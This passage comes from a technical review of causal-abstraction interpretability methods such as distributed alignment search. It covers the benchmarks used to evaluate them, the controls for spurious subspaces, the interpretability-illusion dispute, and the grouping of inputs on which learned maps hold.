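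The researchers start training at a high temperature and lower it gradually. At the end, they round every weight to 0 or 1, so the final test is an ordinary interchange intervention. If the causal model has several variables, each gets its own block of coordinates, with learned boundaries between the blocks. For the two bound checks in PriceTag, Wu and colleagues made both blocks the same size, which simplified training but assumes that the checks need the same number of dimensions.

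This flexibility requires a much larger map. For Alpaca, the full set of directions contains 16.8 million numbers, compared with 4,096 for a single direction. To limit the computation, Wu and colleagues examined only seven of Alpaca's layers, at tokens from the first digit of the price to the end of the prompt. As a control, they also fitted a map at the token just before the price, since Alpaca can't have compared a price it hasn't processed. They ran every fit from three random starting points and reported the best, because gradient descent can get stuck on a poor solution. This is reasonable here because the aim was to find out whether a good map exists, but it overstates how well a single run would usually do.

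Huang and colleagues later went back to choosing the dimension by hand. Trying only powers of two takes at most 13 runs per site for an activation of 4,096 numbers, so there is less need to learn the boundary.

### Isolating one variable: multi-task DAS

Both versions of DAS can produce a subspace that encodes more than the intended variable, unless the training pairs penalise this. In RAVEL's example of changing Paris's continent to Tokyo's, copying all the network's information about Tokyo would produce the counterfactual label, "Asia", but it would also change the answer about Paris's language to "Japanese".

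The RAVEL benchmark paper therefore introduced multi-task DAS, which trains on both kinds of prompt. The counterfactual label is the source's value if the base prompt asks about the chosen attribute, and the base's own answer if it asks about another. The training loss combines the two, so a subspace scores well only if it contains the continent and leaves out the language.

Such a subspace may not exist. If a network computes a city's language from its country, copying the country would also change the language, and no choice of directions could prevent this. A low score on an isolation test can therefore mean that the network links the two attributes, even if the fitting method works perfectly.

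Huang and colleagues avoid this problem because they prompt the model only for the country, so it matters little whether the subspace also encodes the language.

### How DAS compares with other methods

Mueller and colleagues compared DAS with four alternatives in their benchmark, MIB. The simplest copies the whole activation. The other three divide the activation into units and train a mask, a set of on/off switches, that selects which units to copy. The units are individual neurons, principal components (the directions along which activations vary most) or the features of a sparse autoencoder. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network trained to rebuild each activation from a few items in a very large dictionary. The masks are trained on the same counterfactual labels as DAS, but they can only select existing units, while DAS can learn new directions.

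The following table gives IIA in per cent for Llama-3.1 8B, averaged over layers, with the best layer in parentheses. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* quotes these scores from the latest version of MIB and adds a row for random subspaces with as many dimensions as DAS uses.

| What the method copies | Position of the right option, simple questions | Position of the right option, science questions | Carry in two-digit addition | Country of a city |
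|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 33 (33) | 33 (33) | 26 (26) | 51 (51) |
| Whole activation | 46 (68) | 47 (72) | 35 (45) | 47 (53) |
| Autoencoder features | 58 (65) | 55 (67) | 38 (55) | 50 (57) |
| Principal components | 53 (74) | 72 (83) | 37 (56) | 48 (54) |
| Neurons | 66 (73) | 69 (82) | 47 (58) | 53 (59) |
| Subspace found by DAS | 77 (91) | 74 (84) | 54 (65) | 58 (64) |

DAS has the highest average in every column, but equal scores in different columns don't mean equal success, because the floor set by random subspaces varies. Swapping a random subspace changes almost nothing, so it counts as correct whenever the answer should stay the same. In the city task, half the prompts ask about another attribute, which puts the floor near 50%. DAS's average of 58% for the country is about a seventh of the way from that floor to a perfect score. On the simple multiple-choice questions,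 where the floor is 33%, its average of 77% is about two-thirds of the way.

Copying only a subspace is useful when the whole activation also carries information that shouldn't be copied. Suppose the base question labels its options X, C, P and A, and the source question labels them K, B, Q and D, with the correct option in fourth place. Copying the position should produce "A", the base's fourth label. Copying the whole activation tends to copy "D" as well, which isn't an option in the base question. When the variable in MIB is the finished answer instead of its position, copying the whole activation scores 100% at the best layer, so a subspace can't improve on it. In the city task, copying the whole activation does slightly worse than copying a random subspace because it also changes the attributes that should stay the same.

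Addition is the hardest case. The causal variable is the carry from the units column, so copying "no carry" into 17 + 25 should make the network answer 32 instead of 42. On the smaller Gemma-2 2B, DAS averaged 31%, close to the random baseline of 26%. Its best layer reached only 35%, compared with 43% for a mask over neurons. Mueller and colleagues suggest that these networks may have no carry variable, or may encode it in a way that a linear map can't capture. They also note that Llama treats a two-digit number as a single token, while Gemma splits it into digits, which probably explains some of the difference between the two models' results.

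For IOI, MIB instead uses the gap between the scores that GPT-2 Small gives to the two names. For each swap, the benchmark squares the difference between the actual gap and the one the causal model predicts, so lower is better. On the position of the repeated name, the error is 16.19 with the network left alone, 5.87 with a random subspace, 2.45 with whole components copied and 2.20 with DAS. DAS improves little on copying whole components because earlier researchers had already identified the few components that carry this information.

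Mueller and colleagues say they expected DAS to do best, since only DAS builds its directions from the causal model's labels. They were more struck that sparse autoencoder features did no better than plain neurons, despite the hope that such features would match meaningful concepts. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) suggests that not all methods that find their units without labels share this weakness. Its method describes activations by their local geometry. On RAVEL, the resulting units beat both principal components and autoencoder features by 3 to 16 points, and beat the mask over neurons in five of six comparisons.

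Small differences in these scores don't mean much. One of the averages for principal components fell from 42% to 22% between MIB's first version and its latest, although DAS's averages on the multiple-choice and city tasks changed by at most 6 points. Mueller and colleagues also didn't search exhaustively for the best settings of any method. They left out every example that the network answered incorrectly, so MIB measures how well a map describes the network when it answers correctly.

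### Declaring answers instead of writing a causal model

During training, DAS uses the causal model only to determine the answer that should follow each swap. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* therefore replaces the causal model with a shorter specification, called a semantic program. The program consists of a list of the answers that the variable can produce and a transport rule that gives the expected answer after a swap.

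For a multiple-choice question, the list is the question's own labels in order, such as X, C, P and A. The rule is that the base should take on the source's distribution over positions. The researcher doesn't need to know which option is right, because the target comes from the probabilities the frozen network gives to the listed answers. Suppose the network gives 0.70 to C and 0.05 to each of the other three labels. These add up to 0.85, and dividing each by 0.85 gives the distribution (0.06, 0.82, 0.06, 0.06) over the four positions. If this question is the source, training looks for a subspace that gives the base question this distribution over its own four positions.

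The rule can also depend on the prompt. For RAVEL, the target is the source's distribution if the base prompt asks about the chosen attribute and the base's own distribution if it doesn't. Multi-task DAS imposes the same requirement. The method differs from DAS mainly in where its targets come from. Like DAS, it copies the part of the activation that lies along $k$ orthonormal directions and fits those directions by gradient descent.

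This approach leaves out the causal model's intermediate steps but still contains a hypothesis. Listing the labels by position trains the map to find a position, while using a fixed list of all 26 letters trains it to find the finished answer. For some variables, the approach saves the researcher little work. For example, the researcher has to know that 47 + 28 is 75 with the carry and 65 without it to list the carry's two possible results. IOI isn't a true test of the approach, because its targets come from MIB's own causal model.

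On MIB's multiple-choice and addition tasks, the method's best layer matched or beat the published DAS score in ten of twelve comparisons and trailed by about a point in the other two. With Llama, it averaged 80% on the position variable in both sets of questions, well above the random floor of 33%. Part of the lead over DAS came from training for longer on more data. With equal training on one multiple-choice task, DAS scored 91.7% and semantic programs scored between 89.0% and 92.0%, depending on the loss. On RAVEL, DAS was ahead in all six comparisons. The researchers attribute this to unclear targets. When asked for a city's continent, the network gave the correct answer the highest probability among the listed answers only 44% of the time.

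They also tested which parts of the usual training data matter. MIB supplies carefully matched pairs, but shuffling which source went with which base lowered IIA by only 0.07 points with targets read from the network, and by 1.34 points with labels from the causal model. Restricting the sources to the 108 questions that already served as bases lowered IIA by 5.6 points. Varied sources evidently mattered more than careful matching, at least at this one site in Gemma. This supports Huang and colleagues' choice to draw pairs at random from a large pool.

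### Following the network when it is wrong

Reading the targets from the network also allows training on questions that the network gets wrong. *Programmable Semantic Interventions* tested this on school science questions, of which Gemma answered about 80% correctly. The paper fitted one map to the network's own distribution over the four options, another to its preferred option alone, and a third to the right answers. For each map, it then copied the activations in the map's subspace from one new question (the source) to another (the base), and checked whether the network now gave the base question the answer it had given to the source.

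| Training target | Agreement on all 589 pairs (%) | Agreement when the source answer was wrong (%) |
|---|---|---|
| The network's distribution | 94.8 | 85.9 |
| The network's preferred option | 92.9 | 79.3 |
| The right answer | 92.4 | 72.1 |
| No swap | 25.6 | 30.6 |

The maps differ little overall but clearly on the 111 pairs where the network had answered the source question incorrectly. In those cases, the copied activation reflects the network's wrong answer, so training on the right answer trains the map to predict something the activation doesn't support. Most of the benefit of using the full distribution came from keeping the network's confidence in its preferred option. A map trained on that confidence, with the remaining probability spread evenly over the other options, reached 84.7%.

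The right-answer map's results had a standard deviation of 5.6 points over three training runs, so the exact size of its disadvantage is uncertain. On MIB's official score, which uses only questions that the network answers correctly, the right-answer map scored 71.5%, slightly above the 70.0% of the map trained on the network's distribution. A benchmark that leaves out the network's errors can therefore favour a map that is worse at following them.

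It is less clear which kind of map is better for predicting errors. In counterfactual simulation, Huang and colleagues treat an answer as doubtful if copying its variable into verified inputs doesn't produce the answers that should follow from it. Their map is fitted only to correct answers. If such a map fails to identify the variable when the network makes an error, the swaps will fail too, which flags the error. A map that works equally well on wrong answers would describe the network better, but its swaps would succeed whether the answer was right or wrong, so they might not flag errors.

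## Checking that the model uses what the map has found

Gradient descent always returns some subspace, whether or not the network uses it to solve the task. A high IIA is evidence that the network does use it. But IIA compares only final answers, so it leaves open how the swaps produced them. The search may have been flexible enough to build a link between subspace and answer that the network didn't have. A swap may work through a part of the network that stays idle on ordinary inputs, or create an activation that no input would produce. A different causal model may also score just as well. (Middling scores are ambiguous in another way, since an IIA of 70% can hide one group of inputs that the causal model fits and another that it doesn't.)

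### Controls for an overly flexible search

The simplest control is to compare the map with a random subspace of the same size, as in the PriceTag and MIB results. Some tests draw their random directions to match how the activations vary. *Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (2026) warns that in networks where a few entries of every activation are far larger than the rest, those entries dominate the random directions. Every direction under test then looks typical, and the control fails without any obvious sign.

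A random subspace is also untrained, unlike one that DAS finds, so a fairer control runs DAS on a task for which the network has no mechanism. *CausalGym* (Arora, Jurafsky and Potts, 2024) includes such controls in a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks and applies it to Pythia, a family of language models of different sizes trained on the same text.

In one task, the base input is "The author near the senators" and the source input is "The authors near the senators". The first should continue with "is" and the second with "are", so a successful swap makes the network continue the base with "are". Arora and colleagues swapped a single direction at a time, at every layer and at the end of each part of the sentence. They fitted the directions on 400 examples and tested them on 100 others. Their measure is the log odds-ratio,

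$$\log\left(\frac{p(\text{is})}{p(\text{are})}\times\frac{p^*(\text{are})}{p^*(\text{is})}\right),$$

where $p$ is the probability of a word on the base input and $p^*$ is its probability after the swap. A swap with no effect scores 0. If "is" was ten times as likely as "are" before the swap and "are" is ten times as likely as "is" after it, the odds have changed by a factor of 100 and the score is 4.6. A method's overall score takes the best position in each layer and averages over the layers.

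For the control tasks, the researchers kept the same sentences but replaced the two correct words with "dog" and "give". No network should have learned to continue singular subjects with "dog" and plural ones with "give". The method's selectivity is its effect on the real task minus its effect on the control task.

| How the direction was found | Effect, 1 billion parameters | Selectivity | Effect, 6.9 billion parameters | Selectivity |
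|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 10.74 | 3.34 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Probe | 3.66 | 4.24 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference between the two groups' averages | 3.17 | 3.09 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 2.07 | 1.78 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random direction | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

DAS has by far the largest effect. In the 1-billion-parameter model, its swaps multiply the odds by about 46,000 on average, compared with about 39 for a probe. But roughly two-thirds of DAS's score remains when the labels are the control words "dog" and "give", and its selectivity is lower than the probe's. The probe's selectivity exceeds its effect because some of its swaps pushed the control words the wrong way. DAS has the highest selectivity only in the smallest models, with up to 70 million parameters. Comparing the methods only with random directions would not have revealed these differences in selectivity.

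Arora and colleagues also ran DAS on the 1-billion-parameter model at several stages of its training, and DAS found an effect even before training had begun. They note that the Alpaca study had already reported the same for a network with random weights. Such a network has no grammatical mechanism, but its activations still differ between "author" and "authors". DAS can presumably find a direction that picks up this difference and also happens to change the output in the intended way. Maps that aren't restricted to linear functions can even align untrained networks perfectly.

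These controls don't show that everything DAS finds is spurious. The control tasks keep singular and plural sentences apart, so the information about number is in the activations, and only its link to "dog" and "give" is artificial. The log odds-ratio also compares the two words only with each other, so a swap can score well on a control task even if the network would output neither word, which would count as a failure under IIA. A researcher who reports an IIA should also fit the same map to arbitrary labels and report the resulting IIA.

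### Pathways that only the swap activates

A swap along a direction works only if the source and base activations differ along it and a change along it affects the output. In *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023) showed that a direction can get these two properties from unrelated parts of the network. They call this an interpretability illusion.

Their example is a tiny network that copies its input $x$ to its output. Its hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The first neuron varies with the input but does not affect the output, so it is inert. The second neuron could change the output, but it is 0 for every input, so it is dormant. Only the third neuron carries the input to the output.

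Take 1 as the base input and 5 as the source input. Their activations are $(1, 0, 1)$ and $(5, 0, 5)$. Now swap along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$, which combines the inert neuron with the dormant one and gives no weight to the third:

$$(1, 0, 1) + \frac{5 - 1}{\sqrt{2}} \times \frac{(1, 1, 0)}{\sqrt{2}} = (3, 2, 1).$$

The output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$, as if the input had been 5. Every such swap works, so this direction gets a perfect score. But swapping the first neuron alone gives $(5, 0, 1)$ and an output of 1, and swapping the second neuron alone changes nothing. The inert neuron's value differs between the inputs, and the swap transfers part of that difference to the dormant neuron, which changes the output.

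Large networks have plenty of room for such combinations. Each MLP in GPT-2 Small computes 3,072 numbers and compresses them to 768 before adding them to the residual stream. At least 2,304 of the 3,072 dimensions therefore have no later effect. Makelov and colleagues studied the MLP in layer 8 during the IOI task. This MLP lies between the attention heads (separate units within the attention part of a layer) that write the repeated name's position and the heads that read it, but earlier research had found that it contributes little. Makelov and colleagues used DAS to find one direction for the position inside the MLP and another in the residual stream after layer 8.

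They measured how much a swap reduced the gap between the network's scores for the right name and the other name. A reduction of more than 100% means that, on average, the network now scores the other name higher. They also counted how often the answer changed to the other name.

| What the swap replaces | Residual stream: gap reduced (%) | Answers changed (%) | MLP: gap reduced (%) | Answers changed (%) |
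|---|---|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 140.7 | 74.8 | 46.7 | 4.2 |
| Learned direction without its inert part | 127.5 | 63.1 | 13.5 | 0.2 |
| Whole activation | 123.6 | 54.8 | −8 | 0.0 |

In the residual stream, the effect remains after the inert part is removed. No part of the residual stream is inert for every later component, so the researchers removed the part that three key attention heads don't read. When the inert part is removed in the MLP, most of the effect disappears. Swapping the MLP's whole activation makes the network slightly more confident in its original answer.

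The researchers then gave the MLP random weights, and DAS found a direction with an even stronger effect. So the effect seems to depend on where the MLP sits in the network, regardless of what it has learned. They expect to find such a direction in most MLPs that lie between a component that writes a feature and one that reads it. Using more dimensions doesn't solve the problem, because 100-dimensional subspaces showed the same pattern.

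### The reply, and what remains in dispute

Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom developed DAS, object in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* that the test for illusions also rejects good directions. In the tiny network, everyone agrees that the third neuron is the right answer. Its direction, $(0, 0, 1)$, splits into an inert part, $(0, -0.4, 0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. Swapping with the remainder alone gives an output of 1.8 instead of 5, so most of the effect disappears and the test classifies the direction as illusory.

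The 1.8 depends on leaving the remainder at its reduced length. Stretching it to length 1 brings the output back to 5, but it also gives 5 for the illusory direction, because this network's output depends on only one direction. Without stretching, the illusory direction gives 2.6, which looks better than the good direction's result. The test therefore fails in the tiny network with or without stretching, and the objection holds there. GPT-2's MLP has 768 outputs, so good and bad directions have more ways to differ.

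Wu and colleagues also think the evidence from GPT-2 is weak. They see changing 4.2% of answers as a failure to find the variable, the kind of failure IIA is supposed to reveal. They point out that the gap can shrink by half without any change in behaviour, for instance if the probability of the right name falls from 0.505 to 0.5025. Makelov and colleagues had defended their measure by arguing that several components of a network usually contribute to an answer. If three components each closed half the gap, the answer would change, so one such component matters even if it changes few answers by itself.

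In a second experiment, on the larger GPT-2 XL, Makelov and colleagues found directions that changed the model's answer for the Eiffel Tower's location from Paris to Rome. The effect again vanished when they removed the inert part. But they fitted and tested each direction on a single pair of facts. Wu and colleagues reply that such a direction need only make the network return the source's answer, and would probably fail on other facts. This criticism seems right, but it doesn't apply to the IOI result, which Makelov and colleagues tested on new names, places and sentence templates.

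The two groups agree on more than their papers' titles suggest. When Wu and colleagues repeated the IOI experiment, they got an IIA of about 70% in the residual stream and 4% in the MLP, close to the original results. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) cites the illusion paper's 2024 conference version with Atticus Geiger as one of its authors. Geiger also helped devise DAS and write the reply.

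The two groups still disagree about what the MLP result means. The MLP might contain two subspaces that both carry the name's position but cancel each other out, in which case a swap that changes only one of them reveals something real. Makelov and colleagues say they can't rule this out but consider it unlikely, partly because random weights produce the same effect. Wu and colleagues regard these directions as facts about the network's geometry and reject the word "illusion".

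A direction that has a larger effect than the whole activation at the same site is worth investigating further, but the larger effect doesn't by itself prove an illusion. *Whose Effect Is It?* (2026) reports this pattern in the residual stream too, where the learned direction reduced the gap by 140.7% and the whole activation reduced it by 123.6%.

The dispute also matters for predicting correctness. A direction that gets its information from an inert part measures something the network doesn't use, as a probe can, so it lacks the advantage that Huang and colleagues expect from features the network does use. Makelov and colleagues recommend looking in the residual stream, where Huang and colleagues take all their measurements. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) also looks there, and it chooses subspaces for their independence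 from one another rather than the size of their effect, so its search doesn't favour illusory directions.

### Activations that no input produces

In the tiny network, every natural activation has the form $(x, 0, x)$, so no input could produce the swapped activation $(3, 2, 1)$. Swaps often create activations that no input could produce, because they combine parts of two activations. Suppose the natural activations fill a circle of radius 1 around the origin. If the source is $(1, 0)$ and the base is $(0, 1)$, replacing the first coordinate gives $(1, 1)$, which lies outside the circle. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) proved in *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks* that enough swaps of this kind will produce activations outside any shape except a box whose sides line up with the coordinates.

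They then tested three common methods on real networks: adding the average difference between two groups of activations, rebuilding activations with a sparse autoencoder, and swapping subspaces with Boundless DAS. They compared the altered activations with natural ones using the earth mover's distance, which measures how far one set of points must move to match another. All three methods produced activations that were further from natural ones than natural activations are from each other.

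Whether this matters depends on what the researcher wants to claim. Grant and colleagues consider a change harmless to most claims about behaviour if the later layers give the same output with or without it. For example, if later layers use only the sign of a coordinate, a swap can create an unusual combination of values without affecting the output, as long as the sign is right. The same change could still mislead someone who wants to describe the individual steps inside those layers.

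A change to the activations is harmful if it activates a hidden pathway. Grant and colleagues built a small network with two classes of input, A and B, and a neuron that stays at 0 for all of them. Adding the average difference between the classes to a B activation made the network answer A, as intended. But for one of the two B inputs, the answer depended entirely on that neuron, so the experiment showed nothing about how the network normally recognises class A.

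The effects of hidden pathways can also be delayed until the context changes. The researchers extended the network with a third class, C, and an extra value that represents the context. When this value was low, the altered activation still gave A. At 0.9 it gave C, although natural activations never give C at that value. Tests at low values alone would have missed this. Checking the size of the edit doesn't help much either. *Whose Effect Is It?* points out that a swap along one direction can activate a dormant pathway even though it never changes an activation by more than the full difference between source and base.

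Grant and colleagues' remedy is to penalise unnatural activations during training. Suppose a swap should produce an activation in which "above the lower bound" is true and "below the upper bound" is false. They collect natural activations for which the causal model gives these values and average them. The training loss then includes the distance between the swapped activation and this average:

$$\text{total loss} = \text{DAS loss} + \epsilon \times \text{distance from the natural average}.$$

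When they repeated the Alpaca experiment with small values of $\epsilon$, the swapped activations moved closer to the natural ones and IIA did not fall. In a synthetic task with ten classes, they used a version of the distance term by itself and applied it only to the causal subspaces. This reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while IIA stayed above 99%. The resulting maps also worked better on classes left out of the fitting. Across 30 runs, the distance in training explained 73% of the variation in IIA on these new classes.

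This last result is relevant to task variants, which also require a map to work on unfamiliar inputs, but it comes from a small artificial network. The method also reduces both harmless and harmful changes, and Grant and colleagues have no general way to tell them apart. They recommend reporting how far swapped activations are from natural ones and repeating the swaps in varied contexts. Both precautions seem especially important for counterfactual simulation, because combining activations from a reworded prompt and an original one may give a less natural result than combining activations from two original prompts.

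### Several causal models for one network

Even if the swaps are natural and the controls come out well, another causal model might fit the network equally well. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (Méloux, Portet and colleagues, 2025) studies this problem in networks small enough to list the possible explanations. The first network has two hidden layers of three neurons each and computes XOR, which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. XOR is a convenient test because there are many ways to compute it. For example, a network can check that at least one input is true and that they aren't both true, or check separately for "only the first" and "only the second".

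The researchers wrote down two such algorithms and searched for groups of neurons that could carry their intermediate variables. They found 159 different placements of these variables with an IIA of 100%, including some for each algorithm, so a perfect score did not identify which algorithm the network used or which neurons carried its variables.

They also tried the reverse strategy of first finding a part of the network that performs the task on its own and then interpreting its neurons. In the same network, 85 different parts computed XOR perfectly. These parts had 45,543 consistent interpretations in total, an average of about 536 each.

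As the hidden layers grew from two neurons each to five, the median number of perfect placements rose from 8 to 3,700, and the median number of interpretations under the reverse strategy rose from 38 to 910,000. Fewer than 2% of the trained networks had exactly one perfect placement. Training a network on several logic gates at once reduced the number of explanations, but using more than four gates had no clear further effect. In a larger network that distinguishes handwritten zeros from ones, the last few layers alone contained 3,209 parts that worked perfectly.

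It is uncertain how far these counts apply to language models. XOR has only four combinations of inputs, which leaves few different swaps for ruling out a wrong explanation. PriceTag has thousands of combinations, and interchange interventions did separate some of its causal models in Alpaca. But a language model has vastly more places to search, and DAS searches all directions instead of only groups of neurons. Méloux and colleagues argue that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should show why.

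They also question whether an explanation has to be unique, since several may be equally useful for predicting or controlling behaviour. They interpret the dispute over the subspace illusion this way. Makelov and colleagues want to know which mechanism the network normally uses, while the reply defends DAS partly because its results allow researchers to predict and manipulate behaviour. But rival causal models that agree on the original prompts may disagree on altered ones, so a researcher who wants to predict errors on task variants still has a reason to compare them. Choosing the simplest explanation won't always identify a single one, because it didn't in Méloux and colleagues' experiments.

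### Testing IIA on systems with known causal models

Nobody knows the true causal model of a large language model, so it is hard to judge how often IIA is misleading. Méloux, Pimentel and colleagues therefore tested IIA and more than thirty other measures on ten systems whose correct high-level description is known (*Validating Causal Abstraction Metrics on Simulated Complex Systems*, July 2026). The systems include gas particles that follow a gas law, transistors that form logic gates, and a transformer compiled from a short program that ranks numbers. For each system, they also created wrong descriptions and checked whether each measure distinguished them from the correct one.

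Measures based on interventions did best overall. Measures that only compare outputs, or test whether a probe can decode a variable, were much less reliable. But when the researchers planted a specific, subtle error in six small systems, IIA detected it in only two.

The researchers suggest two reasons for this. IIA checks only the final output, so an intermediate variable can have the wrong value without affecting the score. IIA also doesn't test the parts of the system that the causal model leaves out. Their measure, causal abstraction error, addresses both weaknesses. It sets one or more variables to random values in the causal model and in the system, then compares the variables that depend on them. Sometimes it also disturbs the parts that the causal model leaves out, and counts any resulting change as an error. This measure detected all six planted errors, but missed two when it was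 run without the disturbances.

The new measure usually needed only about 30 interventions to detect a wrong description. In the transformer that ranks numbers, the researchers tested a description that was wrong only when the first number was the smallest. With ten numbers, this happens one time in ten, and detecting the error reliably took about 25 interventions. The number of interventions needed grew in proportion to the error's rarity, regardless of how complex the network was. By the same reasoning, detecting the error in a causal model of PriceTag that failed on one prompt in a thousand would take thousands of interventions.

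There are reasons not to replace IIA with this measure in language models yet. The researchers who designed the measure also designed the planted errors. In their tests they supplied the correct map between system and description, whereas DAS has to learn it. They acknowledge that a sufficiently contrived map could still pass. Disturbing everything outside the map with random noise can also create the unnatural activations that Grant and colleagues warn about, and in one of the six small systems these disturbances made the correct description look worse. The causal models for RAVEL and MMLU deliberately leave out most of the computation, so disturbing the omitted part would change answers even if the variable in the causal model were right.

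### Which failure each check catches

| Check | Failure it catches |
|---|---|
| Swap a random subspace of the same size | A score that comes mostly from swaps that shouldn't change the answer |
| Fit the map to an untrained network | A search that gets results without any learned mechanism |
| Fit the map to arbitrary labels | A search that can link the variable to any output |
| Remove the inert part of the subspace, and swap the whole activation for comparison | An effect that relies on a dormant pathway |
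| Measure how far swapped activations are from natural ones | Swaps that put the network in a state no input produces |
| Repeat the swaps in other contexts | Side effects that stay hidden in the original context |
| Fit rival causal models | A good score that other explanations share |
| Compare intermediate variables as well as answers | Wrong steps that lead to the right output |
| Disturb the parts that the causal model leaves out | Influences that the causal model wrongly ignores |

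## Finding the inputs on which the map holds

A middling IIA can be an average over some inputs on which swaps nearly always work and others on which they rarely do. In that case, a failed swap on the first kind of input suggests that something is wrong with the network's answer, while a failed swap on the second kind may only reflect the limits of the map.

### Sorting inputs by which swaps succeed

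Li, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Bucketing the Good Apples*, who are not the team behind the bracket networks, sort inputs in four steps:

1. Keep only the inputs that the network answers correctly.
2. Find a candidate map, either with DAS or by copying the whole activation at a site. Maps with a middling IIA are the ones worth diagnosing.
3. Take a sample of inputs and swap the variable between every pair, in both directions. Link two inputs if the network gives the counterfactual label both times, then look for large groups in which nearly all pairs are linked.
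4. Train a classifier to predict which group a new input belongs to.

A clique is a group in which every pair is linked. Finding the largest one is computationally hard, and a few stray failures can break up an otherwise good group. Li and colleagues therefore accept groups in which at least 98% of pairs are linked. Their search starts from each of the ten best-connected inputs and keeps adding whichever input leaves the share of linked pairs highest, until any addition would take it below 98%. They keep the largest group, remove its inputs and search again. The inputs left at the end form a final group, though they may have nothing in common.

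The third step takes a lot of compute, since 512 inputs require more than 260,000 swaps. Its results also look worse than the map's IIA, because linking a pair takes two successful swaps. If 90% of swaps succeed independently of one another, only 81% of pairs are linked.

### A variable missing from the causal model

The first experiment uses GPT-2 Small, trained to answer true or false about a row of six symbols. The right answer depends on three comparisons between symbols, which we can call A, B and C. The answer is true if A and B both hold, or if C holds. The network got 99.7% of answers right.

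The researchers deliberately started with a causal model that was too simple, containing only the final answer. DAS found a nearly perfect direction for the answer at the end of the prompt, and another at an earlier token with an IIA of about 0.78. When they sorted the inputs by their swaps at the earlier token, "A and B" was false for every input in the main group and true for all the others. The answer depends only on C when "A and B" is false, so the earlier token seems to hold C rather than the full answer.

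The score of 0.78 fits this explanation. Suppose the site holds only C, and each comparison is true half the time. A swap then fails if C is false in the source and "A and B" is true in exactly one of the two inputs. The first condition holds in 50% of cases and the second in 37.5%, so 18.75% of swaps should fail, giving an IIA of 0.81.

The researchers then added "A and B" to the causal model and repeated the procedure at an early site for that variable. This time the groups differed in whether A was true. Two rounds were enough to recover the whole formula and to show that the network computes "(A and B) or C" rather than "(A or C) and (B or C)", although the two formulas always give the same answer.

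But the researchers already knew the formula and could check each group against A, B and C. These three true/false values allow only eight kinds of input. With ordinary text, someone would have to recognise what the inputs in a group have in common, and there would be far more possible answers.

### The middle of a list

In the second experiment, each prompt contains ten statements such as "John fills a cup with beer" and then asks who filled a particular container. Gemma-2-2B-Instruct, a small open model from Google, gets more than 98% of these questions right. The researchers hypothesised that it finds the position of the relevant statement in the list and then retrieves the name from that position. To test this, they copied the whole activation at the end of the prompt rather than fitting a subspace, so the experiment tests the site and the causal model.

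Only 24% of pairs were linked. Most questions in the main group were about the first three statements or the last one, while most of the rest were about the fourth to the ninth. A classifier given only the position of the relevant statement selected new inputs with an IIA of 90%, and one that used sparse autoencoder features from inside the network reached 98%. A swap that did nothing would score only about 25% in a group spread evenly over four positions, so the position hypothesis holds for these inputs. The advantage of the internal features is harder to judge from IIA alone, because a classifier can also raise its score by accepting fewer inputs.

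Gur-Arieh, Geva and Geiger (2025), in *Mixing Mechanisms*, had already found the same weakness by checking each position separately. They also worked out what the network does in the middle of the list. In one of their examples, the base prompt says that Ann loves ale, Joe loves jam, Pete loves pie and Tim loves tea, and asks what Tim loves. The source prompt says that Joe loves ale, Ann loves pie, Pete loves jam and Tim loves tea, and asks what Ann loves. The answer after the swap depends on what the network uses to find it:

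| What the swap carries over from the source | Answer to the base question |
|---|---|
| The position of the relevant statement (second) | jam |
| The name in the question (Ann) | ale |
| A pointer to the source's answer (pie) | pie |
| Nothing | tea |

Gur-Arieh and colleagues call these three mechanisms positional, lexical and reflexive. In lists of 20 statements, the positional mechanism determined the answer almost alone at both ends of the list, but accounted for only about 20% of answers in the middle. Many of the other answers in the middle came from statements close to the correct position, as if the network represented that position only roughly.

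The lexical and reflexive mechanisms make up for this, and how much each contributes depends on the question. If the question asks for the last word in a statement, the network relies mainly on the lexical mechanism. If it gives the later word and asks for the earlier one, the network relies mainly on the reflexive mechanism's pointer, because the activation at "Tim" can't contain anything about the "tea" that follows.

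The pointer is hard to distinguish from the answer itself, so the researchers changed the source's answer to "cod", which didn't appear in the base prompt. Copying the activation at the usual layer no longer produced the source's answer, as expected if the activation held a pointer, because the base prompt contained no "cod" to point to. Copying it one layer later did produce "cod", because by then the network had retrieved the word.

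They combined the three mechanisms in one causal model, which gives each statement $i$ in the list a score:

$$Y_i = w_{\text{pos}}\,\mathcal{N}(i \mid i_P, \sigma^2) + w_{\text{lex}}\,[i = i_L] + w_{\text{ref}}\,[i = i_R]$$

Here $i_P$, $i_L$ and $i_R$ are the statements that the positional, lexical and reflexive mechanisms select. Each square bracket equals 1 if the condition inside it holds and 0 otherwise. The positional term is a bell curve, $\mathcal{N}$, that is wider for statements in the middle of the list, so some of its weight goes to neighbouring statements. The weights $w_{\text{lex}}$ and $w_{\text{ref}}$ also vary with position in the list.

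The researchers compared this model's predictions with the network's average answers after swaps, on a scale where 1 means identical. The combined model scored 0.95. Position alone scored 0.44, worse than giving every statement the same probability (0.50). They found the same mixture of mechanisms in nine language models with 2 to 72 billion parameters.

The swaps reveal three mechanisms only because the researchers made the mechanisms select different statements. On an ordinary prompt all three select the same statement, so the network can answer correctly even where the positional signal is weak. A predictor that treated every failed position swap as a sign of error would wrongly predict many errors in the middle of the list.

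### Groups that are consistent for a trivial reason

The third experiment uses RAVEL's question about the language spoken in a city. Li and colleagues fitted a subspace in Llama-3.1-8B with multi-task DAS, to isolate the language from the city's other attributes. On new examples its IIA was only 14.3%, and about 10% of pairs were linked. Sorting produced groups of English-speaking and Spanish-speaking cities, each with an IIA of around 98%, and a remainder with a very low IIA. A classifier predicted the groups of new cities with 90% accuracy. The researchers conclude that the subspace separates a few major languages but doesn't represent language in general.

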